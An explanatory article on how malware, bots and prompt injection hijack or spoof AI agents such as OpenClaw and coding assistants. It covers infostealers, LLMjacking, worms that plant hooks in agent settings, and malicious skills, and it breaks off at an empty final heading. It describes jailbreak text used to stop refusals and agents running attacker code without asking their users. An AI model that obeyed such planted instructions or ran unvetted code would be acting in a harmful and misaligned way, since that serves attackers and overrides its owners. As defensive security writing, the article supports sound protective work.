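# Hijacking and Spoofing of AI Agents by Malware and Bots: Attack Routes and Defences

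## What can be taken over or faked in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out on someone's behalf. While a chatbot can suggest a train, an agent can also buy the ticket, put the trip in the calendar and write to the hotel. To do this, it needs passwords, some memory of earlier work and permission to act, all of which are useful to a criminal. Hijacking means making someone else's agent work for the attacker, or using its credentials for the attacker's purposes. Spoofing means posing as an agent without controlling the real one. Attackers do much of this with malware, which is software written to do harm, and with bots, which are automated programs that send requests or messages and may or may not use a language model.

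### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that reads its owner's mail, browses the web and runs commands on the owner's computer. Many of the security cases of 2026 involve it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It changed its name several times, so reports from January 2026 call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. The OpenClaw Foundation now looks after it and released version 2.0 in August 2026. Owners talk to OpenClaw through a messaging app such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. It is self-hosted, meaning that owners install it on a computer or a rented server, so they have to protect the machine that holds its files and keys.

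The language model decides what the agent does, and it usually runs outside the owner's machine. Owners connect OpenClaw to a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, or run one on their own hardware. With a company's model, every prompt goes to that company's servers, while sessions, memory and settings stay on the owner's machine, according to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*. A model alone can only return text. The harness, the program around the model, turns that text into actions by running tools. It also sends the model its input and stores the settings and memory. The core of OpenClaw's harness is the Gateway, a process that runs continuously in the background, receives chat messages and controls which tools the agent may use.

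Suppose the owner asks the assistant to save this month's invoices in a tax folder. The harness combines the standing instructions, a list of tools, some memory and the new message into one long text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search, adds the emails it finds to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model then outputs a request for a download, then one for a command that moves the file, and so on. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

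An OpenClaw agent's standing instructions are ordinary text files. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of the project's documentation, AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, SOUL.md the persona and tone, and USER.md the owner's preferences and relationships. OpenClaw loads all three at the start of every session, so anyone who can edit them can give the agent orders that persist after a restart. AGENTS.md also has a section on tools, but it is only guidance for the model; the harness's settings determine which tools exist.

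The agent's memory is stored alongside these files, in a log for each day and a file of durable facts and decisions meant only for private sessions, not group chats. The agent writes much of this itself. If a stranger's email leads it to record something false, that record can affect what it does weeks later. Dehghantanha lists writable memory as a place where an attacker can make a lasting change to the agent's goal.

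OpenClaw's tools let the agent read and write files, run shell commands (typed commands that operate a computer), control a browser, search the web and send messages. A skill is an add-on of instructions, and often code, that teaches the agent a task, such as how to use a particular booking service. OpenClaw looks for skills in several folders, and a skill in the agent's own workspace overrides any skill of the same name that came with the program. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

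An attacker can also take the agent's credentials, which include passwords, keys to the model account, and tokens (secret strings that grant access to whoever presents them). OpenClaw stores these in a configuration file, a credentials folder and several databases, all outside the workspace, according to its *Secrets, storage, and logs*. Older releases kept the login profiles for models in JSON files, a plain text format. Transcripts of past sessions can also contain secrets that the owner pasted into a chat.

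An agent can still reach credentials kept outside its workspace, because the workspace is only its default folder. Its tools can open files elsewhere on the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off area. OpenClaw warns that an agent can use its own file or shell tools to read a key stored on disk in plain text.

A stranger can also copy the features that identify an agent to others, without access to the agent itself. These include the name and picture on its chat account and, for some assistants, an avatar, which is a digital face, voice or body that represents them to others. They also include the user agent string sent with each website request, a line of text that names the program making the request and that anyone can forge.

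### Hijacking and spoofing

A hijacker uses the real agent or its real credentials, while a spoofer only imitates its name or appearance. For example, a stranger hijacks a mail assistant by getting instructions to it that make it forward them a contract. The mail provider sees the correct account, token and computer, and only the purpose of the request is false. A thief who copies the token is also a hijacker, even without touching the agent, because the token is genuine. A spoofer might open a Telegram account with the assistant's name and picture and ask the owner for a password, but can't read any mail until the owner sends it.

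Hijacking and spoofing need different defences. An identity check can expose the false Telegram account but not the hijacked assistant, which still has its real identity. Locking down the assistant does nothing to stop the false account. Some attacks use both methods, since an owner who answers the false account may hand over the token that makes hijacking possible.

Institutions use these terms differently. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses "agent hijacking" only for planting malicious instructions in data that an agent may take in. Its test results therefore leave out stolen tokens and infected skills. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, treats goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply chain weaknesses as separate risks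 for agents.

An agent can also do harm without any outsider involved, which is neither hijacking nor spoofing. For example, an owner asks the agent to clear out old photos and it deletes the wrong folder. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call this "harmful misoperation" and consider it most likely when instructions are vague, when the agent sees only part of an interface, or when a task has many dependent steps. The damage and the log may both be the same as in an attack, with the log showing the owner's agent running a permitted command under the owner's account. To establish that the agent was hijacked, an investigator has to find what an outsider contributed, such as an email, a skill or a foreign login.

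### Why agents are exposed

Much of computer security depends on keeping instructions separate from data, which language models do not do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. On a badly built website, a visitor can type a database command into a form and the database will execute it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. Language models can't be protected this way because they receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. They repeatedly predict the most likely next piece of text, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

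Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads while working, in order to change what it does. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model that scores applications to approve it, and the model may comply. The attacker needs no access to the agent. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can carry instructions even when only the owner can message the assistant. OpenClaw puts markers around such content to show that it comes from outside, but the markers are also just text and do not force the model to ignore what is between them.

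A hijacked agent can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because it acts with its owner's authority. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on its host without asking the owner first, and OpenClaw's *Security* describes this as an intentional choice for an assistant with a single trusted operator. Anyone the owner allows to message the assistant shares that authority, so a colleague in a workplace chat could have it open the owner's private files. OpenClaw therefore supports one person, or one team whose members trust each other, per Gateway, and does not promise to protect hostile users from one another.

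Programmers have called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there let a compiler, a program that translates source code, write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

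No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. A program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a handle that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a handle instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a handle for it.

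The mail assistant is in the compiler's position because it holds its owner's authority while a stranger's email supplies the target. The compiler's code received the user's file name separately from its own and lacked only a way to act on the difference. In a typical agent, however, the owner's request and the stranger's sentence are in the same text, and the harness cannot reliably determine which one led the model to call a tool. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. The resulting advice is to judge a system by the worst an attacker could do with its tools and to put the limits in ordinary code outside the model.

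Li and colleagues point out that agents like OpenClaw take in untrusted content, continue tasks on their own, accept extensions, and often run with access to files and credentials. They call each property "individually manageable" and argue that the danger comes from having all four in one loop. They offer no experiments to support this argument about design, but removing one property shows why the combination matters. If an assistant reads strangers' mail but can only draft replies, an attacker can do little worse than make it produce a bad draft. A stranger also has nowhere to plant instructions for an assistant that runs commands but reads only its owner's messages.

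AI agents also have ordinary software flaws. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw by software layer and by the kind of trust that failed. The count probably omits many problems caused by mixing instructions with data, because OpenClaw usually closes reports without action if they show a successful prompt injection but no breach of a login, sandbox or other technical boundary.

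### The routes of attack

Dehghantanha divides hijackers into outsiders who message the agent, people who control content it reads, suppliers of its components, insiders, and services that an attacker has already compromised. A spoofer doesn't need to be in any of these positions, since a copied name or voice may be enough.

| Attacker's starting point | What the attacker takes or fakes | Who is deceived |
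|---|---|---|
| An infostealer on the owner's computer (malware that copies passwords, keys and files and sends them to its operator) | Takes tokens, keys, memory and instruction files | The services that accept the stolen keys |
| A stolen model key, or an agent or model server left open to the internet | Takes the use of the model at the owner's expense ("LLMjacking"), and sometimes the agent itself | The model provider, which bills the owner |
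| An infected package, skill or project file | Takes control of the agent's instructions, hooks or code | The owner or developer who installs or opens it |
| Text in a web page, email or document | Takes control of the agent's next actions | The agent, and then the services that trust it |
| Permission to message a shared agent | Takes the use of its tools and files | The agent, which acts for every permitted sender with the same authority |
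| Another agent, hijacked or fake | Takes or fakes a place among cooperating agents, for instance with a false agent card (a published description of an agent's identity and abilities) | The other agents |
| A bot that sends a forged user agent string | Fakes the name of a well-known agent | The websites it visits |
| A copied name, logo or download page | Fakes an AI assistant | People looking for the real assistant |
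| Recordings of a face or voice, or access to an avatar's account | Fakes the avatar, or takes over the real one | Viewers, callers and colleagues |

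## How does malware steal an agent's credentials or its model?

On 13 February 2026 an infostealer copied the OpenClaw folder from a victim's computer and sent it to the malware's operator. The folder held the assistant's keys, instructions and memory. Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks infostealer infections, published the case. Alon Gal, its chief technology officer, told the news site The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a ready-made infostealer that has existed since late 2018.

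### The OpenClaw theft

Infostealers are often hidden in something the victim wants to install. Wiz, a cloud security company, found some in fake game files, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026). Once the malware runs, it collects whatever matches its search rules, and the operator can use the data or sell it.

The February infostealer had no module written to interpret OpenClaw's files. Hudson Rock attributes the theft to a broad search for certain file types and folder names, and gives OpenClaw's folder as an example. Paubox, an email security company that cites the news site BleepingComputer, describes a search for words such as "token" and "private key". A search list that included the folder's name would mean someone had already thought of OpenClaw as a target, whereas a search only for those words could have stolen secrets from any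 program that keeps them in ordinary files.

The configuration file, openclaw.json, contained the victim's email address, the location of the workspace and the token for the Gateway. A thief with this token could connect to the Gateway and use the agent. Hudson Rock adds that a thief could also pose as the owner's own app when sending requests to the Gateway. Both attacks require a computer that can reach the Gateway over the network. The Hacker News reports that SecurityScorecard, another security company, found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, but Hudson Rock did not establish whether this victim's was one of them.

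A second file, device.json, held a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures and the public key lets others check them. OpenClaw uses the pair to link devices and sign messages, so anyone with a copy of the private key can sign as the victim's device. Hudson Rock believes a thief could use this to pass OpenClaw's device checks and access encrypted logs or linked cloud services, but it did not demonstrate such a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* repeats the claim, qualified with "apparently". The thief would also need a service that still accepted the key.

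The personality file, soul.md, gives a thief no access to accounts or systems by itself, but a thief could learn from it what the agent does without asking. This victim's copy told the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. Such details could help the thief write a message that the agent will obey or build a convincing imitation of the agent. To change the agent's behaviour, the thief would have to edit the original file on the victim's machine, not just steal a copy.

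The malware also took AGENTS.md and the memory files. Hudson Rock says the memory files "likely" contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, a guess based on the instructions in soul.md. If it's right, these may be the most lasting loss, because the owner can't cancel them the way they could cancel a token, and the thief can use them for blackmail or a well-informed scam without connecting to anything.

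Hudson Rock observed that the files left the machine and published images of several of them, but it only inferred what a thief could do with them. The prediction of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity came from an automated assessment by its AI system, Enki. Neither Hudson Rock nor the press reports describe anyone using the stolen token or device key.

### Infostealers that look for AI tools

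Hudson Rock expected criminals to write dedicated modules to target agents, and they soon did so for coding assistants. The infostealer Kynx has a module named DevGrabber that collects data from eight tools, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, according to Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data*. For several of these, it takes the local database that stores sessions and workspace data. OpenClaw is not among the eight. The security company SOCRadar traced Kynx to a January 2026 advertisement on a Turkish game-modding forum, where the seller claimed to have written it with help from Google's Gemini.

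Early versions of another infostealer, Aoki, targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. Coker (2026) reports in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that the newest version the security company Symantec had found by October 2026 also takes files and tokens belonging to Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants. A coding assistant's token may also give the thief access to the developer's code repositories and cloud services. Gen Digital, an antivirus maker, linked similar thefts on Macs to a program called Djinn Stealer.

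It is harder to tell how many agents these programs have stolen credentials from. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) reports that SpyCloud, a company that recovers stolen data, has counted more than 130,000 WardenStealer infections since August 2026. WardenStealer takes tokens for Claude Code and Codex, but many victims may have had no such tokens. Gen Digital detected infostealers of all kinds on the devices of 3.3 million customers in the first half of 2026. That figure covers only people who run its software, and a detection can mean that the software blocked the theft.

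The identity company Okta examined a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that Okta found 44,791 tokens in the common JSON web token format, of which 555 were probably for AI services. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted tokens, mostly from OpenAI. Okta also found 24 working AI service keys, which let a program use a model without logging in through a web page.

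A thief can use an encrypted token without being able to read it. When a user logs in with a password and a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, the service gives the browser a token and then accepts that token as proof of the login. A thief who loads the token into another browser skips both the password and the code.

Criminals have used stolen AI logins in this way. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) quotes an email in which Anthropic warned some Claude users that someone was using infostealers to copy their login sessions and then "consume their usage". An affected user had posted the email online. Anthropic signed those users out and removed their saved payment cards. Customers who had turned on automatic top-ups could have lost more than their monthly allowance, because the thief's use could trigger new purchases. The email is good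 evidence that thieves used the accounts to run the model, but it does not describe anyone taking over a personal agent with its memory and keys, as the thief in the OpenClaw case could have attempted.

### LLMjacking

In LLMjacking, the thief sends prompts to a model at the victim's expense, without copying the model. The thief needs either a stolen key to a paid account or a model server that accepts requests from anyone. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024, when attackers stole cloud credentials and checked which models they could use with them. Sysdig also reports that researchers have found about 175,000 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, in more than 130 countries.

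In the summer of 2026, Symantec caught an attack agent designed to run on other people's models. The company had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The attackers mistook it for a real service and sent it their agent's full instructions (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

The agent works in the same loop as an ordinary assistant, but its parts belong to different people. The attackers run the harness and the tools, but use a model on one victim's server. The harness carries out the model's tool calls against another victim's computers, while the server's owner pays for the planning. This also hides the attackers from the model's maker, which might otherwise ban their account.

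The agent looks for self-hosted model servers, hastily built test systems, the gateways that companies put in front of their paid accounts, and MCP servers, which connect models to tools. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that most AI tools accept requests in the same format, so a single scanner can find all of these.

The captured request included about 74 tools. Some scanned the internet for targets and broke into sites built with common web software. Others copied databases, collected credentials or controlled a botnet (a network of infected computers). In a mode the operators named "Skynet", the model was to keep infecting machines and installing cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

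Commercial models often refuse such work, so the operators added text meant to prevent refusals. The text described reading keys and configuration files as ordinary software development. It also told the model to play a fictional companion who was devoted to the operator and would consider any refusal a betrayal.

A day later, the model received a request from another address to decode a disguised script. The script would have installed software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, hidden it under an inconspicuous name and erased the logs. Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, adds that the script searched for the folders of go2rtc, a video-streaming program common in surveillance and smart-home systems.

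The honeypot ran none of this. Antipov writes that nobody has confirmed a successful break-in at a real target. The captured history contained three earlier attempts, all against a legal training platform, where the agent found nothing to exploit. The 74 tools and 100,000 steps therefore reflect what the operators hoped for, and nobody outside the group knows how well the agent performs.

Press reports also give a figure of 127,000 requests, which counts everything that reached the honeypot from tens of thousands of addresses, not only the agent's own activity. According to Markovic, most of these requests were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

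Other companies' decoys have caught tools similar to Symantec's find. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, three operators used the security company Zenity's decoy model servers to run software for breaking into or analysing websites and systems. Sysdig saw an attacker do much the same on 12 June. In October, Sekoia, a French security company, described an intruder on its decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents. The intruder stole the decoy's credentials and tried to turn its agent into a hacking assistant, which is close to the misuse that Hudson Rock feared.

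Some thieves resell the access. Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a supply chain behind these attacks that found open models, checked that they worked and made money from the access. These counts measure how hard criminals are looking, but they are weak evidence of how many real owners lose money, because decoys are designed to attract attackers.

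Google and its incident-response company Mandiant, which investigated break-ins at customers, have reported real losses. In the worst cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also describes underground markets for the credentials that open such accounts.

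The attackers' most common way in was an exposed or stolen cloud credential. Wiz found that keys for AI platforms make up only about 5% of the secrets that infostealers take. Credentials for Amazon's cloud make up 46% and those for Google's 13%, IntelFusions reports. Cloud companies also sell access to language models, so a thief may be able to run up a bill for model use with an ordinary cloud credential. The 5% figure may therefore understate the share of stolen secrets that can be used this way.

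### Protecting stored tokens and keys

The usual protections for stored secrets limit what a thief can do from another computer. They do much less against malware still running on the victim's machine, where it can often act with the agent's rights.

Short-lived tokens reduce the value of old stolen data. Most of the JSON web tokens in Okta's sample were valid for between a few minutes and an hour. By the day of the release, only 1,843 of all the tokens Okta found, about 4%, had not expired. The original thieves may have had more working tokens, since they had the data first. The main weakness is the longer-lived refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens so that its user doesn't have to log in again every hour. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* points out that malware can steal the refresh token as well. Malware that remains on the machine can also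 copy each new token as it appears.

A security chip can keep a private key from leaving the machine because it produces signatures on request without releasing the key. If the OpenClaw victim's device key had been in such a chip, the file search would have found no private key to copy. Google has added a related protection to Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials. According to The Hacker News, it ties a login session to a key on one device, so a copied session token fails elsewhere. Malware on that device can still request signatures from the chip or use the victim's open browser. The feature also protects only browser sessions, but agents often use model keys that work from any computer.

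An organisation can restrict the network addresses from which a service accepts those keys. The service then rejects a stolen key used from any other address. But a thief who still controls the infected machine can send requests through it, so that they arrive from an approved address.

Keeping secrets out of plain text would have helped against the February infostealer, which copied files as it found them. An owner can encrypt secrets or move them to the operating system's password store. But an agent that runs unattended has to unlock its secrets without anyone typing a password, so it needs access to whatever unlocks them. Malware running under the same user account can often use that access too. Hudson Rock notes that infostealers already have modules for decrypting Chrome and Telegram files. Moving the keys to a separate online vault has a similar limit. The Hacker News reports that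 in some cases Google investigated, attackers used the cloud permissions they had gained to take passwords and keys from such vaults.

A thief can use a stolen Gateway token only if the gateway is reachable, so one defence is to close the gateway to outside connections. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* advises people who use a model server on a single computer to let it accept connections only from that computer. This also stops strangers from using the model for free. However, malware on the same computer can still connect and pass along an outsider's commands. Closing the gateway also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen key to a cloud model, because the thief contacts the provider directly.

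A spending limit on the model account caps the bill if other protections fail. Cancelling stolen tokens and keys locks the thief out if the owner removes the malware first or uses a clean computer to cancel them. Otherwise, the infostealer can steal the replacements as soon as the owner saves them.

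## How do infected packages, skills and project files take control of an agent?

Attackers can also reach an agent through something its owner installs or opens. Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). They share their own projects on sites such as GitHub as repositories, which are folders of files with a record of every change. Coding agents install packages and open repositories for their owners. A project folder can also hold settings and instructions that the agent will follow.

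### The Shai-Hulud worms

The Shai-Hulud worms, a family of malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, spread through package registries and, since May 2026, through the settings of coding agents. On 19 May an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of about 323 packages in rapid bursts. In *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, Carlsen-Phelan of Sonar, which sells software that checks code, calls this wave the first real attack designed to persist through AI coding sessions.

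An infection begins when a developer, or an agent working for one, installs a poisoned package. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. The attacker's script downloads Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and uses it to start malware that steals credentials. In the May wave, the malware searched more than 80 environment variables (values passed to programs) and more than 130 file locations. It sent the results to a server disguised as a collector of performance data.

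So far the worm behaves like an ordinary infostealer, but it then looks for the settings of coding tools. It adds a hook to the project settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the malware runs whenever a session starts. In the editor VS Code, it adds a task that runs whenever someone opens the folder. If the developer later removes the poisoned package, the hook stays in the project's settings, and the next session starts the malware again. The malware also searches the disk for other projects and adds the same hook to them.

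The harness runs the hook without involving the language model, so a model that is good at refusing malicious instructions gives no protection. For tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the worm instead adds instructions to the instruction files that the model reads. The model can refuse to follow these, which in the samples described in Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) are to run the malware silently and not mention it to the user.

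In June the worm also began to spread without packages. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Ariel Fogel, 2026) describes two related versions, Miasma and Hades. With one stolen GitHub token, the worm adds its hooks to every repository that the victim can change. A colleague who downloads one of these repositories and opens it in a coding tool becomes the next victim, without installing anything. In one case the worm made the same change to five repositories belonging to the programmer Ionut-Cristian Florescu within 49 seconds. Its code looked for the files of fourteen AI tools, including Codex, Gemini and Copilot.

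The next large wave began on 4 August, when someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used npm package. According to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), the worm added five files to as many as 50 branches (parallel versions of a project) in each repository it reached. The hook for Claude Code started a script in VS Code's folder, while the task for VS Code started one in Claude Code's folder. A reviewer who checked only one folder would therefore see a settings file but not the script it started.

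### How far the worms spread

| Wave | Date in 2026 | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 19 May | About 323 npm packages | Carlsen-Phelan |
| Miasma and Hades | June | 73 Microsoft repositories; about 37 releases on PyPI | Fogel, partly from the security company StepSecurity |
| keyv wave | 4 August | Between 428 and 444 npm packages | WorkOS, from three security companies |

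The three companies that counted the August wave nearly agree on the number of packages but not on the number of poisoned versions. Aikido reported 1,381 versions, JFrog more than 1,700 and SafeDep 2,234. SafeDep found 1,684 by searching the registry and the other 550, which had already been withdrawn, in records of past publications. A company that searched only the registry would have missed those 550, and the total also depended on the hour of the search.

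Yassin and Rapoport (2026), in *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier*, give a much higher figure for August, more than 800 packages, but don't explain how they counted. Three separate counts close to 440 are better evidence, although the higher figure may include packages that the other counts left out because they used a different definition.

None of these figures measures the number of victims. The packages in the August wave have about 2 billion downloads a month between them, but that includes clean versions and automated systems that download the same package repeatedly. Fogel came closer to measuring actual theft by counting roughly 88 encrypted batches of stolen credentials in two GitHub accounts that the worm used in June. Both accounts went offline during the investigation, so the real number is probably higher.

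### Valid signatures on poisoned packages

Some packages come with a build attestation, a signed statement of the source code and automated build system that produced them. StepSecurity found code in Hades that obtains permission to publish from inside GitHub's build service and then creates attestations for poisoned packages. Reports have described these attestations as forged.

In the keyv case, the attestation was genuine. The attacker put malicious code into keyv's real source, and keyv's real build system then built, signed and published it. The attestation correctly identified the build system, but an attestation can't show that the maintainer approved the code.

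The name attached to a change is even weaker evidence. SafeDep found that the change adding the August hooks carried the name of GitHub's automation account and a green "verified" badge. GitHub signs changes made through its website or programming interface, but the person making the change can enter any author's name. Other malicious changes spoofed an AI agent by using the name "claude", although Claude had not written them. A reviewer might not examine such a change closely in a project where agents often update settings.

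### The order of clean-up

Cancelling stolen tokens at once, as owners usually do after a theft, could cause these worms to delete their files. Fogel describes a background program in Hades that stays active for about 72 hours, keeps testing the stolen GitHub token and deletes the user's home folder if GitHub rejects it. Cancelling the token from a clean computer doesn't prevent this, because the program on the infected machine still detects the rejection. Fogel advises disconnecting the machine from the network, removing the monitoring program and only then cancelling the token.

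It is less certain that the August version would have deleted anything. SafeDep reported a monitor that checks the token every 60 seconds and, if the token is rejected, runs a command supplied by the attacker. It did not know what the command was. JFrog found the installer for the monitor but no code that started it, and considered the monitor an unfinished or reserve feature. WorkOS recommends searching for the monitor's files before cancelling anything, which is sensible whether SafeDep or JFrog is right.

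Some guides leave out this precaution. Tenable advises replacing GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package, because the worm needs them to spread. Carlsen-Phelan also lists replacing credentials as a step before looking for the monitor. The thief can use the token until the owner cancels it, but searching a disconnected machine is quick, and files without a backup may be lost permanently. If the search finds the monitor, WorkOS advises rebuilding the machine rather than trying to clean it.

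### Malicious skills

A skill can be almost entirely plain text, so its author can misuse an agent without writing any malware. ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, had this problem from the beginning. Bitdefender, an antivirus maker, reported in early February 2026 that about 17% of the skills it had analysed were malicious. Koi Security listed 341 malicious skills. Ido Levi's blog describes nine malicious skills from one publisher that exploited no software flaw and were downloaded about 6,880 times in total.

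ClawHub responded by scanning skills with ClawScan and VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked.

Two of the skills posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a site for traders. Each listed a prerequisite, which was to follow the instructions on an outside page. Those instructions included a command that downloaded an infostealer for Macs. An agent that can run shell commands could complete this step for its owner. Ordinary malware needs code to fetch and start a file, but here a sentence of English is enough because the agent already has the tools and the permission.

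The harmful command was on the outside page, where the attacker could change it without touching the skill. A scanner that checked only the skill's files would find a request to visit a page, which many legitimate skills also contain. But the prerequisite followed the same pattern as more than 300 skills from the February campaign, and ClawHub's automated audit still passed one of the two skills and gave no verdict on the other.

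A third skill, omnicogg, used a cruder method. Its README, the file that introduces a project, began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills misused the agent's judgement and money without installing any malware. Money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and use its links, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after people installed the skill. An antivirus program has nothing to detect, because the harm comes from advice that serves the publisher instead of the owner.

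Letssendit had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared wallet that its operator controlled. The operator would then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and could sell at a profit once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. These finds show that the screening failed, but not how often, because Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined.

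The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories for its July 2026 report, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). During the first half of the year, the number of skills it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000.

If the final count refers to all 900,000 skills, about one in 300 was malicious, far below Bitdefender's 17%. The two companies looked at different collections, and Bitdefender's covered the first weeks of one marketplace during a malware campaign. ESET's total also includes skills offered openly to criminals as attack tools, which don't threaten the person who installs them. Part of the increase may reflect a growing supply of skills or better detection.

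Even well-known products can be tampered with. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace carried a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Only people who installed or updated it there during that time were at risk. A member of Anthropic's technical staff said the versions in the company's own channels were unaffected.

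### Agents that run what they inspect

Developers often ask an agent to check unfamiliar code before they use it. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published Friendly Fire, an attack on this kind of check.

Researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an ordinary Python library for looking up locations. A short note in the README recommended running a security checker before submitting changes. The checker was a script that also started a malicious program. Next to the program, the researchers placed harmless source code with a matching name, so that the program appeared to have been built from it. They then asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder.

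The agent read the README, examined the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking the user. The note described a plausible way to complete the user's task and contained no suspicious instructions.

The attack worked on four versions of Claude Code, with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing for the others. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate.

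Both agents were in a mode where a second AI check can approve most commands in place of the user. AI Now calls the setup "out-of-the-box" because it needed no add-ons, but users must choose this mode. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a guide for Codex users, argues that Codex's default settings would block the attack. AI Now's response to this kind of objection is that requiring a person to approve every step defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that people soon approve requests without reading them. So the default settings may well stop the attack, but only for users willing to work that way.

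Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy for reporting security flaws covers this kind of attack. AI Now informed both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack. AI Now does not mention a reply from either company in its account.

In June, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that normal-looking setup steps could lead Claude Code to download and run outside code, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. Skila AI summarises a March 2026 study in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed malicious instructions hidden in README files in up to 85% of cases. Fifteen experienced developers reviewed the same files, and none identified the attacks. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a quick human review.

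Researchers found that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had installed untrusted packages on company networks. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, told journalists that agents treat suppliers' documentation as "ground truth" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, 2026).

### The AGENTS.md attack

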